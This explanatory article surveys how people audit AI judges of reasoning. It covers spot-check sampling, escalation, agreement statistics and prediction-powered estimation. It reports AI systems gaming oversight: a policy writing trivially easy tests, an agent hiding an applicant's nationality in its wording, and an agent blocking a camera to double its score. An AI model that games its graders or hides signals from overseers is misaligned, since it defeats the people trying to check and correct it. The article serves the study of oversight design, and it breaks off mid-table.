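# Human auditing and escalation for AI judges of reasoning

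## Why people still check AI judges of reasoning, and how a checking scheme is built

An AI judge is an AI model that grades another model's output or its own. The first judges mostly compared chatbot answers, but judges now also grade reasoning, the chain of intermediate steps that a language model writes on its way to a final answer. Developers use the grades to compare models and as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards whatever scores well. The policy is the model whose reasoning the judge grades, and it may be learning from those grades. Some judges are general-purpose models that follow written instructions, while others, called verifiers, are specially trained to find errors in solutions or proofs.

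AI judges make mistakes, and a policy in training can learn to exploit them. The usual safeguards are human auditing, in which people review a share of the judge's verdicts, and escalation, in which a verdict that some signal marks as doubtful goes to a person or a stronger judge. Both take skilled people's time, which is scarce.

### Grading the steps and grading the answer

Suppose a bag holds 64 balls, 16 of them red, and the question asks for the chance of drawing a red one, in lowest terms. A policy writes:

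1. Each of the 64 balls has the same chance of coming out.
2. The chance of red is therefore 16/64.
3. Cancel the 6 on top against the 6 below, which leaves 1/4.
4. The answer is 1/4.

The answer is right and step 3 is nonsense. The same move would turn 12/24 into 1/4.

Grading by final answer gives this solution full marks. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an outcome reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, while a process reward is the sum of separate scores for each step, $\sum_t r_t$. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reprints typical instructions for this step grading, in which the judge receives the problem and the numbered steps and returns a verdict on each step. A step that builds on an earlier error also counts as incorrect, so steps 3 and 4 both fail. Under a more lenient convention, step 4 would pass, so a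 judge and a human reviewer who follow different conventions will disagree about it even if they agree on the mathematics.

The digit-cancelling slip is an example from Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. Their annotators studied a small model trained only on final answers and sorted its unsound routes to correct answers into six kinds. The most common kind, with 34 of 131 instances, was performing an operation without checking its precondition, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 21 were "Miracle Steps", where the right expression appears without derivation. Stronger models also reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. On 32 questions that the researchers picked because they invite such shortcuts, this happened in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

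Rewarding by answer also penalizes correct steps. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) broke 1,000 solutions by another small model into steps. In solutions with a correct answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would have earned the same reward as the correct ones. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct but would have been penalized. Outcome rewards are easy to collect, though, wherever a program can check the answer. Step rewards are harder to collect, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a policy can game them more easily if they are poorly defined.

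### Endorsement, given and predicted

Some researchers want step grading because outcomes can be unavailable or misleading, a concern that has little to do with mathematics scores. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, from the research organisation Ought, argued that many important tasks, such as long-range forecasting or policy decisions, offer no outcome to grade within a useful time. Where a measurable outcome does exist, it argued, a capable enough system will eventually find ways to make the measurement look good. Supervising the reasoning avoids both problems, provided that somebody can tell good reasoning from bad. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) added that rewarding each correct step directly trains a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans".

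Human endorsement here means a qualified person's approval of how a conclusion was reached. It can differ from correctness, since a sound proof may be too opaque for anyone to approve, and people do approve flawed ones.

The most exact version of the idea is a training method called MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, but a MONA agent learns only from the immediate reward plus an approval score, $r^I + r^A$. The approval score is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, made without seeing the result. A plan therefore earns nothing extra if it succeeds for reasons the overseer cannot follow. In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a program and then the program itself. Under ordinary training it learned to write tests so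 easy that almost any program would pass, but under MONA it did not.

The method also fails to reward brilliant moves that no overseer would have foreseen. It does not protect against a single bad step that fools the overseer, and the researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

All of this assumes that the overseer can keep up. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's view that people alone cannot oversee very capable systems, particularly at machine scale and speed, and that AI has to help. Farquhar and colleagues likewise allow for AI approvers. But when an AI judge approves a step, it is predicting that a person would endorse it, without any person having done so, and the prediction may be wrong in ways that benefit the policy.

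Farquhar and colleagues give an example of how delegating oversight can go wrong. An agent that summarises loan applications must not use the applicant's nationality, but it hides the nationality in the wording of its summary. The overseer asks a prediction market how well the agent will do. Traders spot the hidden signal, correctly forecast a high reward and bid accordingly, so the overseer approves a trick that nobody has explained.

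There is little direct evidence on how much is lost when a learned approver replaces an exact one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in a toy grid world where an agent can block a camera and then score twice. In the best run with learned approval, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. That run had 1,536 training steps, while the original had about a million, so the shortfall may be due more to short training than to learned approval.

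### The human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to keep predicted human approval close to actual approval (full text in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*). Whenever the system needs human feedback, it consults a person with a tiny probability, say 0.001%. The person gets the relevant context and may answer long after the decision. Whether or not it consults the person, the system predicts what they would say if consulted and acts on that prediction.

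One person can then oversee many machines. That person can also spend hours on a choice the machine made in a second, so the standard the system predicts may be better than any that a hurried supervisor could give in real time.

Christiano gives two reasons why the probability of consulting a person cannot fall to zero, even when the system acts on its own prediction. First, the predictor needs training data. A weak predictor may need regular consultation, whereas a sophisticated one could infer much from other knowledge of people (for example, somebody who asks for care with some boxes will object to dropping them). Second, reviewers need practice, since a person consulted once a century may have forgotten how to do the job. Christiano considers the practice requirement very weak, because one reviewer can serve thousands of machines and so still see a few cases a day.

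Christiano also concedes the main weakness, that the predictor can be wrong about what people would approve. With a poor predictor, the system can make blunders that a live supervisor would have stopped. When the predictor is very good, every failure comes from either a rare prediction error or a mistake the person would have made too.

An AI judge of reasoning is a predictor of this kind, and the coin landing heads corresponds to a spot-check, which is human review of a verdict picked at random with a known probability. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, a follow-up by Christiano, compares this scheme with the usual practice of labelling a set of examples before deployment. Examples labelled in advance go stale, and they may contain accidental patterns that fail to hold later. If cases are chosen for checking after the system has made its decisions, and the system cannot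 foresee the choice, then the checked cases cannot differ noticeably from the unchecked ones, so good behaviour on the checked cases is evidence of good behaviour on the rest. This guarantee covers typical behaviour, but a fault that occurs once in a million decisions can stay out of the sample for years.

### Measuring agreement between judge and people

Take a judge that grades 100,000 reasoning steps a week and accepts 90,000 of them, with enough human time to review 500. The audit rate, the share of verdicts that people review, is 0.5%. (At Christiano's 0.001% they would see one step a week.)

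Checking even 500 steps takes a lot of work. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematically trained annotators labeled 1,860 steps of olympiad-level solutions. This took more than 500 hours, including several rounds of review, or about 16 minutes a step. At that pace, 500 steps would take about 130 hours, and all 100,000 would need a staff of nearly 700. Easier material would go faster.

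Suppose the 500 steps are a random draw from the whole week, and the reviews come out like this:

| | People approve | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 430 | 20 | 450 |
| Judge rejects | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 450 | 50 | 500 |

The 20 steps at the top right are false acceptances: the judge approved them and a qualified person would not. The 20 at the bottom left are false rejections. Scaled up to the week, each group comes to about 4,000 steps, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size. The false acceptance rate depends on the denominator, since these steps make up only 4.4% of those the judge accepted but 40% of those that people rejected.

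The agreement rate is the share of cases where the judge and the person give the same verdict, here 460 of 500, or 92%. A judge that accepted every step without reading it would score 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each side approves,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. In the table, both sides approve 90% of steps, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.10/0.18, or 0.56. For the judge that accepts everything, chance agreement is 0.90 and kappa is 0.

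Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models against their expert labels and found that the weaker ones marked nearly every step as correct. Llama 3.3 70B's scores imply that it passed about nine in ten of the invalid steps. Even a fairly strong open model approved a step that claimed an identity held in general after proving it at only one point.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest comparison of agreement figures, based on about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges. The judges compared pairs of whole answers, not reasoning steps. On MT-Bench, where the label is the answer that human experts preferred, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the label 84.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 84.8%, which makes them look interchangeable. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, Llama agreed 66.4% of the time (kappa 0.28) and Claude 95.6% (kappa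 0.88). Anyone who chose Llama based on its MT-Bench result would have had a judge that was not far above chance on JudgeBench.

Norman and colleagues also report that kappa on MT-Bench is 34 to 41 points below the agreement rate for every judge, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement, which cannot explain all of it. With three equally likely labels (first answer, second answer, tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report 0.48. The agreement rate excludes cases that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. JudgeBench shows the effect of chance agreement more clearly. GPT-4o agreed with 66.7% of the labels there and had a kappa of 0.31, about what the formula gives when guessing would be right half the time.

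Kappa is also hard to interpret when one verdict dominates. If a judge and human reviewers each rejected five of 500 steps, but never the same one, they would agree on 98% of the steps. Kappa would still be slightly below zero, and that value would depend on only ten steps. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) uses judges to detect coding agents overstepping their limits. The same judge had a kappa of 0.85 on one kind of violation and −0.02 on another, and the researchers attribute much of the spread to the rarity of violations. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because of this problem.

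*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends instead averaging the share of good cases accepted and the share of bad cases rejected. On this measure, the judge in the table gets 78% and the one that accepts everything gets 50%. For step grading, it seems safest to publish the whole table, since all of these measures can be calculated from it.

No formula determines which people an AI judge should agree with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge that matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but the majority of experts in only 51%.

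### The four parts of a checking scheme

A full scheme combines random spot-checks, escalation, drift monitoring and a rule for what follows a failed check.

Spot-checks are the only part of the scheme that covers verdicts that didn't look suspicious. They find errors the judge makes with full confidence, including kinds nobody had thought of, and because the sample is random, they give an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate. They are bad at finding rare faults. If 20 of the week's 100,000 steps share a dangerous flaw, a random sample of 500 has roughly a one in ten chance of including any of them.

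Escalation aims to catch individual errors, ideally before they enter the policy's reward. A case may be escalated because the judge has low confidence or changes its verdict when asked again. The confidence threshold usually comes from a calibration set of human-labelled cases. Coverage is the share of cases that the judge decides alone. If all 500 reviews went to escalated steps, coverage would be 99.5%, and with a good signal the reviewers would find far more mistakes than in a random sample. But escalation misses errors that the judge makes confidently and consistently. Among the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent on repetition, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest bias towards an answer's position in the pair. Asking it twice would have caught almost none of that bias. The escalated cases also can't be used to estimate the error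 rate for the rest, because they were chosen for being doubtful.

Drift monitoring looks for change over time. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update the models they host without notice, so a judge validated in March may be a different judge in June. Spot-checks would show rising disagreement between the judge and human reviewers, but not its cause. An anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled cases that the current judge regrades at intervals, helps to separate the possible causes. If the judge's verdicts on these cases change, the judge has drifted. If people regrade the set and their verdicts change, human standards have drifted. If both stay the same while disagreement in the spot-checks grows, the policy has probably begun to produce reasoning unlike anything in the set.

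The rule for a failed check states what counts as failure and what happens next, such as grading similar steps again, correcting the judge, or halting training on its rewards. It is easy to leave out because it doesn't detect errors, but its purpose is to deal with the verdicts nobody reviewed. In the table above, people found 20 false acceptances, and overturning only those would leave nearly 4,000 more in that week's rewards. Christiano's loop includes a modest rule of this kind, because each human answer becomes training data for the predictor. That improves later verdicts, but a policy that has already trained on the bad ones keeps what it learned from them.

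## Theory: how many random human checks are needed

In the running example, the judge graded 100,000 steps in a week. People reviewed a random 500 of them and disagreed with the judge on 40, or 8%. The standard error of a disagreement rate $p$ measured on $n$ random checks is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Here that is 1.2 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 2.4 points either way.

The number of steps the judge graded hardly affects the margin of error. The margin depends on it only through a factor of $\sqrt{1-n/N}$, where $n$ is the number of steps checked and $N$ is the number graded. For 500 checks out of 100,000, that factor is 0.997. The same 500 checks would still give a margin of 2.4 points if the judge had graded 10 million steps, and 2.3 if it had graded only 5,000. A fixed audit rate is therefore a poor way to set the workload. A rate of 0.5% yields 25 reviews in a week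 with 5,000 steps, too few to tell an error rate of 8% from one of 15%. In a week with 10 million steps, it yields 50,000 reviews, far more than an overall estimate needs.

Halving the margin takes four times as many checks. At the *Hard2Verify* annotators' pace of 16 minutes a step, 2,000 checks would take about 530 hours. Estimates for part of the sample are less precise than the overall estimate because they are based on fewer checks. People rejected only 50 of the 500 steps, so the estimate that the judge accepts 40% of bad steps has a margin of about 14 points.

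These margins apply when reviewers draw each step independently. To judge the sixth step of a solution, a reviewer has to read the first five, and may be tempted to grade the whole solution. Grading whole solutions gives less information per check because errors cluster within solutions, especially when a step built on an error also counts as a failure. If reviewers graded 50 solutions of ten steps each, and disagreements within a solution had a correlation of 0.3, the 500 checks would give about the same precision as 135 independent ones.

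### Clean samples and rare faults

Suppose reviewers check the judge's verdicts on 300 random steps and find no errors. If the judge's error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%, so the reviewers can put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, $n$ checks with no errors give a 95% upper limit of $3/n$ on the error rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 checks with no errors, or 800 hours of work at 16 minutes per check.

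The same arithmetic applies to finding a rare fault. If one step in 1,000 contains it, there are about 100 such steps in the week, and 500 checks have a $1-0.999^{500}$, or 39%, chance of including at least one. A 95% chance again takes about 3,000 checks, or six weeks at 500 a week. In that time, the policy could have received rewards for about 600 faulty steps. Reviewers also sometimes fail to recognise the fault in a step they check.

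### Adding a human correction to the judge's average

So far the judge's own verdicts have played no part in the estimates. They can help with a common question, namely what share of all the policy's steps people would approve. Write $J$ for the judge's verdict and $H$ for the human one, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The estimate takes the judge's average over all $N$ steps and adds the average gap between human and judge on the $n$ checked steps, $S$:

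$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in S}\left(H_j - J_j\right).$$

In the running example the first term is 0.90. Each false acceptance adds −1 to the second sum and each false rejection adds +1, so the 20 of each cancel and the estimate is 90%. Suppose that a week later the judge accepts 94,000 steps, and 500 new checks find 35 false acceptances and 10 false rejections. The correction is now −25/500, or −0.05, which gives an estimate of 89%. The policy appears to have improved by four points on the judge's raw figures, but the corrected estimates show no improvement.

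Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It works however biased the judge is. On average the first term equals the judge's approval rate and the second equals the human rate minus the judge's, so the judge's rate drops out of the sum. As Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, derive, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(J)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(H-J)}{n}.$$

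With many cheap verdicts the first part nearly vanishes, and the number of human checks again decides the precision. (The formula treats the checked and unchecked steps as separate samples, which makes almost no difference when the checks are a small share.)

The correction is still needed when the agreement rate is reported. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with agreement $r$ can misstate a model's score by as much as $1-r$ in either direction. With 92% agreement, the judge's approval rate could be 8 points too high for one policy and 8 points too low for another, which could reverse a true difference of up to 16 points. They also show how a judge can rank better models lower. If a model correctly answers every question the judge gets right and some that the judge gets wrong, the judge marks those extra correct answers as wrong.

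*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student wants to know whether new style rules improve an AI system's written feedback. A judge scores 60 practice sessions under each version. The judge favours long answers, and the new rules make answers shorter, so its scores are biased against the new version. Its agreement with human scores still looks reassuring, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83. Correcting the scores with human labels can remove the bias even if nobody has diagnosed it, provided that the labelled cases are a random sample and the human labels are good.

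An unbiased estimate that uses the judge can still be barely more precise than one based on human reviews alone. In the running example, 500 human reviews alone give an approval rate of 90%, plus or minus 2.6 points. Adding the judge reduces the margin only to 2.5 points. The gap $H-J$ varies almost as much as the human verdicts, because the judge errs on 8% of steps and people reject only 10%.

The remedy is to give the judge less weight:

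$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in S} H_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in S} J_j\right).$$

This starts from the human average and adjusts it if the sample has a different share of judge-approved steps than the whole week. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the earlier estimate, and $\lambda=0$ gives the human average alone. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the best $\lambda$ is about $\operatorname{Cov}(H,J)/\operatorname{Var}(J)$, which makes the variance $1-\rho^2$ times that of human reviews alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. In the running example, $\rho$ is 0.56 and $\rho^2$ is 0.31, so the margin falls to 2.2 points and the 500 reviews give the same precision as about 720 without the judge.

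### Escalated cases and unequal audit rates

People often review doubtful verdicts more than others. Suppose the judge marks 5,000 of the week's 100,000 verdicts as doubtful, and 2,300 of those are wrong, along with 5,700 of the 95,000 confident ones. The overall error rate is 8%, as before. If all 500 reviews go to doubtful verdicts, reviewers will find about 230 errors, nearly six times as many as in a random sample. But they can't work out the judge's overall accuracy from this 46% error rate, because it would be the same whether the confident verdicts contained no errors or 20,000.

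Suppose the team now reviews 250 randomly chosen verdicts from each group. On average, it finds 115 errors among the doubtful verdicts and 15 among the confident ones. The raw error rate in the sample is 130 out of 500, or 26%, more than three times the true rate. The team can correct this because it knows each verdict's probability of being audited. Each doubtful verdict had a 1 in 20 chance of review, so it represents 20 verdicts, while each confident one represents 380. The weighted total is 115 × 20 + 15 × 380 = 8,000 errors, or 8%.

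Weighting requires that every verdict had some chance of review and that the team recorded that chance. The same estimate can then include escalated verdicts. A verdict that the rules always escalate has an audit probability of 1, so it represents only itself, and random spot-checks cover the rest.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, builds weighting into the correction. With $\pi_i$ for the audit probability of case $i$ and $R_i$ equal to 1 if a person reviewed it and 0 otherwise, the estimate becomes

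$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[J_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\left(H_i - J_i\right)\right].$$

The estimate counts the judge's verdict for every case. For each reviewed case, it adds the human verdict minus the judge's, scaled up to represent the cases that nobody reviewed. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it stays valid if either the prediction of the human verdict or the model of which cases get reviewed is correct. In medical studies with missing data, researchers often have to guess both, but here the team sets the review probabilities itself, so the estimate is valid even with a poor judge.

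Finding errors and measuring the error rate require different allocations of reviews. The even split above finds more than three times as many errors as random sampling, but its margin of error on the overall error rate is 2.8 points instead of 2.4, because only 250 of its reviews cover 95% of the verdicts.

### How many reviews a judge can save

Kim turns the variance formula into a way to plan a study. Let $n^*$ be the number of human reviews that would give the desired precision without a judge. If everybody's cases have the same audit probability, the number needed with a judge works out as

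$$n = \frac{n^*(1-\rho^2)}{1-\rho^2\, n^*/N}.$$

With $n^*=200$ and a judge whose verdicts explain 70% of the variance in human ratings ($\rho^2=0.70$), 65 human reviews give the same precision as 200 would without the judge, provided the judge grades 2,000 cases. If it grades only 400, about 93 human reviews are needed.

As $N$ grows, $n$ falls towards a floor of $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, which is 60 in this example. With a weak judge, this floor is close to $n^*$, so judging more cases barely reduces the number of human reviews needed. At $\rho^2=0.1$ and $n^*=100$, going from 200 judged cases to 400 lowers the human reviews only from 95 to 92. At $\rho^2=0.8$, the same change lowers them from 33 to 25.

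For yes-or-no verdicts, 0.70 is hard to reach. If the judge and people each approve 90% of steps, as in the running example, they must agree on about 97% of steps to reach it. The judge in the example agrees with people on 92%, which gives a floor of $0.69\,n^*$. The team would still need about 1,390 human reviews to get the precision of 2,000.

The planner also needs a value for $\rho^2$ before the study, usually from a small pilot. If the pilot overestimates it, the study will have too few reviews. In Kim's example, if the true value were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the 65 reviews would be equivalent to only about 126.

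Judges are often better at some kinds of case than others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a language model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 (weighted kappa) across 21 aspects. When accuracy varies like this, it makes sense to divide the cases into strata and review more where the judge predicts human judgments poorly. Kim gives an example with 1,000 cases in two equal strata, with $\rho^2$ of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other and a target of $n^*=200$. The design that needs the fewest reviews has 33 in the first stratum and 61 in the second, 94 in all. A design with 150 in the first and 45 in the second also meets the target, but it takes 195 reviews, about twice as many.

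That comparison is with a bad allocation, though. A single audit rate for both strata would need about 101 reviews by the same formula, so stratifying saves 7%. Kim puts the saving at up to 12.9% when the judge is very good on one stratum and nearly useless on the other (0.8 against 0.1), and at barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. These savings are calculated from the formula, not measured with a real judge. They suggest that a team should stratify if it already knows where its judge is weak, but shouldn't expect to cut the work by much.

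### When the judge is no better than the policy

The number of human labels a judge can save therefore depends on $\rho^2$, and Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on it. Let $b$ be the share of the evaluated model's outputs that are truly good, and $A$ the share that the judge labels correctly. If $0.5 \le A \le b$, so that the judge is wrong at least as often as the model it grades, then $\rho^2 \le 0.5$. The floor in Kim's formula is then at least half of $n^*$, so even unlimited use of the judge saves at most half the human labels.

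When a judge's errors are as common as the failures it is supposed to detect, many of its rejections can be wrong. Suppose a policy gets 90% of steps right, and a judge is also right 90% of the time but makes only false rejections. The judge rejects every bad step, but it also rejects an equal number of good ones, so only half its rejections are correct.

Dorner and colleagues also show that no unbiased estimator can beat this limit if scores are yes-or-no, humans label a uniformly random subset, and there is no further modelling of how scores depend on the individual case. Comparing $A$ with $b$ makes sense only if judging is about as hard as doing the task. For a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the policy, they give a looser bound. If the judge makes $\epsilon$ times as many mistakes as the policy, it can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most $2/\epsilon$. In the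 running example, the judge errs on 8% of steps and the policy on 10%, so the bound is 2.5, while the actual factor is only about 1.4.

They then calculated $\rho^2$ on existing benchmark results to find the largest possible saving in practice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they replaced the answer key with another model's answers. On MT-Bench, they compared GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers with those of experts. The saving factor stayed below two almost everywhere, even when a somewhat stronger model judged a weaker one, and it was often well below two on MMLU. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker than its judges. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little, and pushed the factor slightly above two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B.

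These models date from 2023 and 2024, and neither benchmark grades reasoning steps. The theorem doesn't depend on the models' age, but its main condition may well fail for step grading, because checking a given step can be much easier than finding the proof. Dorner and colleagues list such tasks, along with those that have enough data to train a specialised evaluator, as tasks where the limit can be avoided. A good verifier could therefore save more than half the labels. The table of human and judge verdicts from a random sample is enough to calculate $\rho^2$, which shows whether a particular verifier does.

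Adding more judges is a less promising solution. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested a panel of 32 models on language-inference questions, which ask how one sentence bears on another. Many people had labelled each question. The panel matched the spread of human opinion about as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human labels per question would, depending on the dataset. Extrapolating to an unlimited panel raised the upper figure only to 4.0, because the models tend to make the same errors. Replacing one or two strong but redundant models with weaker, more independent ones improved the panels. On this evidence, a panel can be a better judge than one model, but enlarging it soon stops helping.

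### Letting the audit rate follow human disagreement

Instead of fixing strata in advance, a team can set the audit probability case by case and adjust it as human verdicts come in. The most developed scheme is AAELI, from Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*. It audits each case in proportion to $\sigma$, the expected standard deviation of the human verdict given everything known beforehand, including the judges' outputs:

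$$\pi = \sigma/\tau, \quad \text{but never below a fixed floor or above } 1.$$

The constant $\tau$ keeps the average audit rate within budget. If the available information suggests a 50% chance that a person would approve a step, $\sigma$ is 0.5. If it suggests 99%, $\sigma$ is 0.1, and the step is audited one-fifth as often. The floor gives every case some chance of an audit and stops the weights $1/\pi$ from growing so large that a single surprising review greatly changes the estimate.

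Nobody knows $\sigma$ in advance, so AAELI audits cases uniformly at random until it has at least 30 human labels. It then trains a model to predict human verdicts and their variability, and updates it as more labels arrive. Each audit probability may depend on past labels and on the current case, but not on the human verdict for that case. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) describes a similar scheme that samples cases more often when the prediction is uncertain, and mixes in uniform sampling to keep every probability above zero.

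The gain over a single audit rate depends on how much $\sigma$ varies between cases. Gao and colleagues show that, when neither limit on $\pi$ binds, the variance per case falls by $\operatorname{Var}(\sigma)/r$, where $r$ is the average audit rate. If people are equally predictable on every case, there is no gain. The groups in the example above, with error rates of 46% and 6%, have standard deviations of 0.50 and 0.24, so the best plan for measuring the error rate is to audit doubtful verdicts about twice as often as confident ones. Doubtful verdicts then get 50 of the 500 reviews. The resulting estimate is as precise as one from about 525 reviews divided in proportion to group size, a gain of 5%.

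AAELI also lets a team check the results continuously and stop whenever it likes. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one look at a sample size fixed in advance. A team that recalculates it after every review, and stops when the result seems good enough, will be wrong more than 5% of the time. AAELI instead produces a sequence of intervals, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value.

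AAELI builds the interval from a set of imaginary bets. For each possible value of the true rate, a gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets against that value. If the value is correct, the game is fair, and the chance that the stake ever grows to 20 is at most 5%. AAELI discards every value whose gambler has reached 20, and the remaining values form the interval.

Gao and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They estimated how often one AI judge agreed with the human votes, using three cheaper judges as helpers. AAELI needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval to a width of 0.10, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. At the same width, AAELI saved about 15% on a set of political news articles and 17% on headlines labelled as misinformation or real.

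An interval that stays valid under continuous monitoring takes more human labels than one calculated once. At Chatbot Arena's agreement rate of about 62%, a single interval of the same width, calculated after a fixed number of random checks, would take roughly 360 human labels with no help from a judge. A team has reason to collect the extra labels if it wants to halt a training run as soon as the error rate looks too high, but little reason if it can commit to a weekly sample of fixed size and look once.

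AAELI also assumes that all cases come from the same population and that human labels contain no errors. A policy in training keeps changing the population, so an interval built up over many weeks would describe a mixture of old and new behaviour.

### Does uncertainty-driven auditing beat a fixed rate?

*Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) seems to contradict Gao and colleagues. It re-examines a scheme from *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) that audits cases more often where the predictor seems likely to be wrong. To guard against bad uncertainty estimates, the scheme gives equal weight to this rule and a fixed audit rate. Sfyraki and Wang varied the weights on the election survey that Zrnic and Candès had used, and the intervals were slightly narrower with the fixed rate alone. The fixed rate also did about as well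 as the mixture, or a little better, on politeness ratings, wine reviews and synthetic data.

They then proved that a learning algorithm that sets the audit probability over time will converge to a constant, the highest rate the budget allows. The theorem covers only rules that set the probability before the current case is seen, so it does not show that uncertainty is useless for choosing what to audit. Such rules cannot audit hard cases more often than easy ones. They can only vary the rate over time, and since a higher rate always gives a more precise estimate, they may as well use the whole budget evenly.

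AAELI uses the current case to set the probability, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Sfyraki and Wang themselves restate Zrnic and Candès's result that the ideal rule sets the probability according to the expected size of the predictor's error on the current case. With a good predictor, this expected size is the same quantity as Gao and colleagues' $\sigma$. The two sets of theorems are therefore compatible.

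The experimental results also agree more than they appear to. On synthetic data, Gao and colleagues kept their own estimation method and changed only the audit rule. Choosing cases by the judges' uncertainty did about as well as auditing at a fixed rate, similar to what Sfyraki and Wang found. Choosing them by disagreement among the judges did much worse. Only the rule learned from human labels beat the fixed rate, saving 10.4% of the labels. A judge can be uncertain about a step that every mathematician would accept, or confident about one on which people disagree, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to where human labels will be informative.

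Some of AAELI's larger advantages have little to do with how it chooses cases. In the synthetic test with continuous monitoring, it needed 620 labels to reach an interval width of 0.10, against 1,121 for Sfyraki and Wang's method. But that method provides only ordinary intervals, so Gao and colleagues had to add a betting procedure to it. When every method calculated one interval at the end, with a 20% audit rate, the widths were 0.034 for AAELI, 0.036 for Zrnic and Candès's method and 0.037 for Sfyraki and Wang's. The synthetic data also favoured adaptive auditing, because the researchers had made one-fifth of the cases much less predictable than the rest.

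A fixed rate is therefore a sensible default for estimating how good a judge is. It needs no uncertainty model and loses perhaps a tenth of the labels' value in conditions like these. Adaptive auditing is more attractive when human labels already show that people's verdicts are far more predictable on some kinds of step than on others. None of these datasets contains reasoning steps, so the gain from adaptive auditing on such steps has yet to be measured.

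### Correcting with the judge's known error rates

An older method, from medical testing, starts from how often the judge accepts good cases (its sensitivity, $q_1$) and how often it rejects bad ones (its specificity, $q_0$). If the judge approves a share $\hat p$ of all cases, the corrected share is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this to AI judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for error in the estimated rates. Its standard example is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which overestimates the accuracy of models whose true accuracy is below 75% and underestimates that of better ones. If such a judge approves 30% of a very large test set, a confidence interval narrower than 0.1 requires about 200 human-labelled cases, half good and half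 bad.

This correction can be worse than having no judge, because dividing by $q_0+q_1-1$ magnifies any error in the estimated rates. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges on Chatbot Arena gave a more precise result than using the same human labels directly, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier comparison of chatbot answers, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to improve on the human labels alone. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula shows that both must be at least 85% for the judge to help, and higher if the true share is far from one half.

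Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples whenever the checked cases are a random subset. For yes-or-no verdicts, the version with the best $\lambda$ is as precise as any such method can be. The difference is large in the running example, where sensitivity is 0.96 and specificity 0.60:

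| Estimate of the share of steps people approve, from 500 random reviews | Margin of error (points) | Human-only reviews with equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews alone | 2.6 | 500 |
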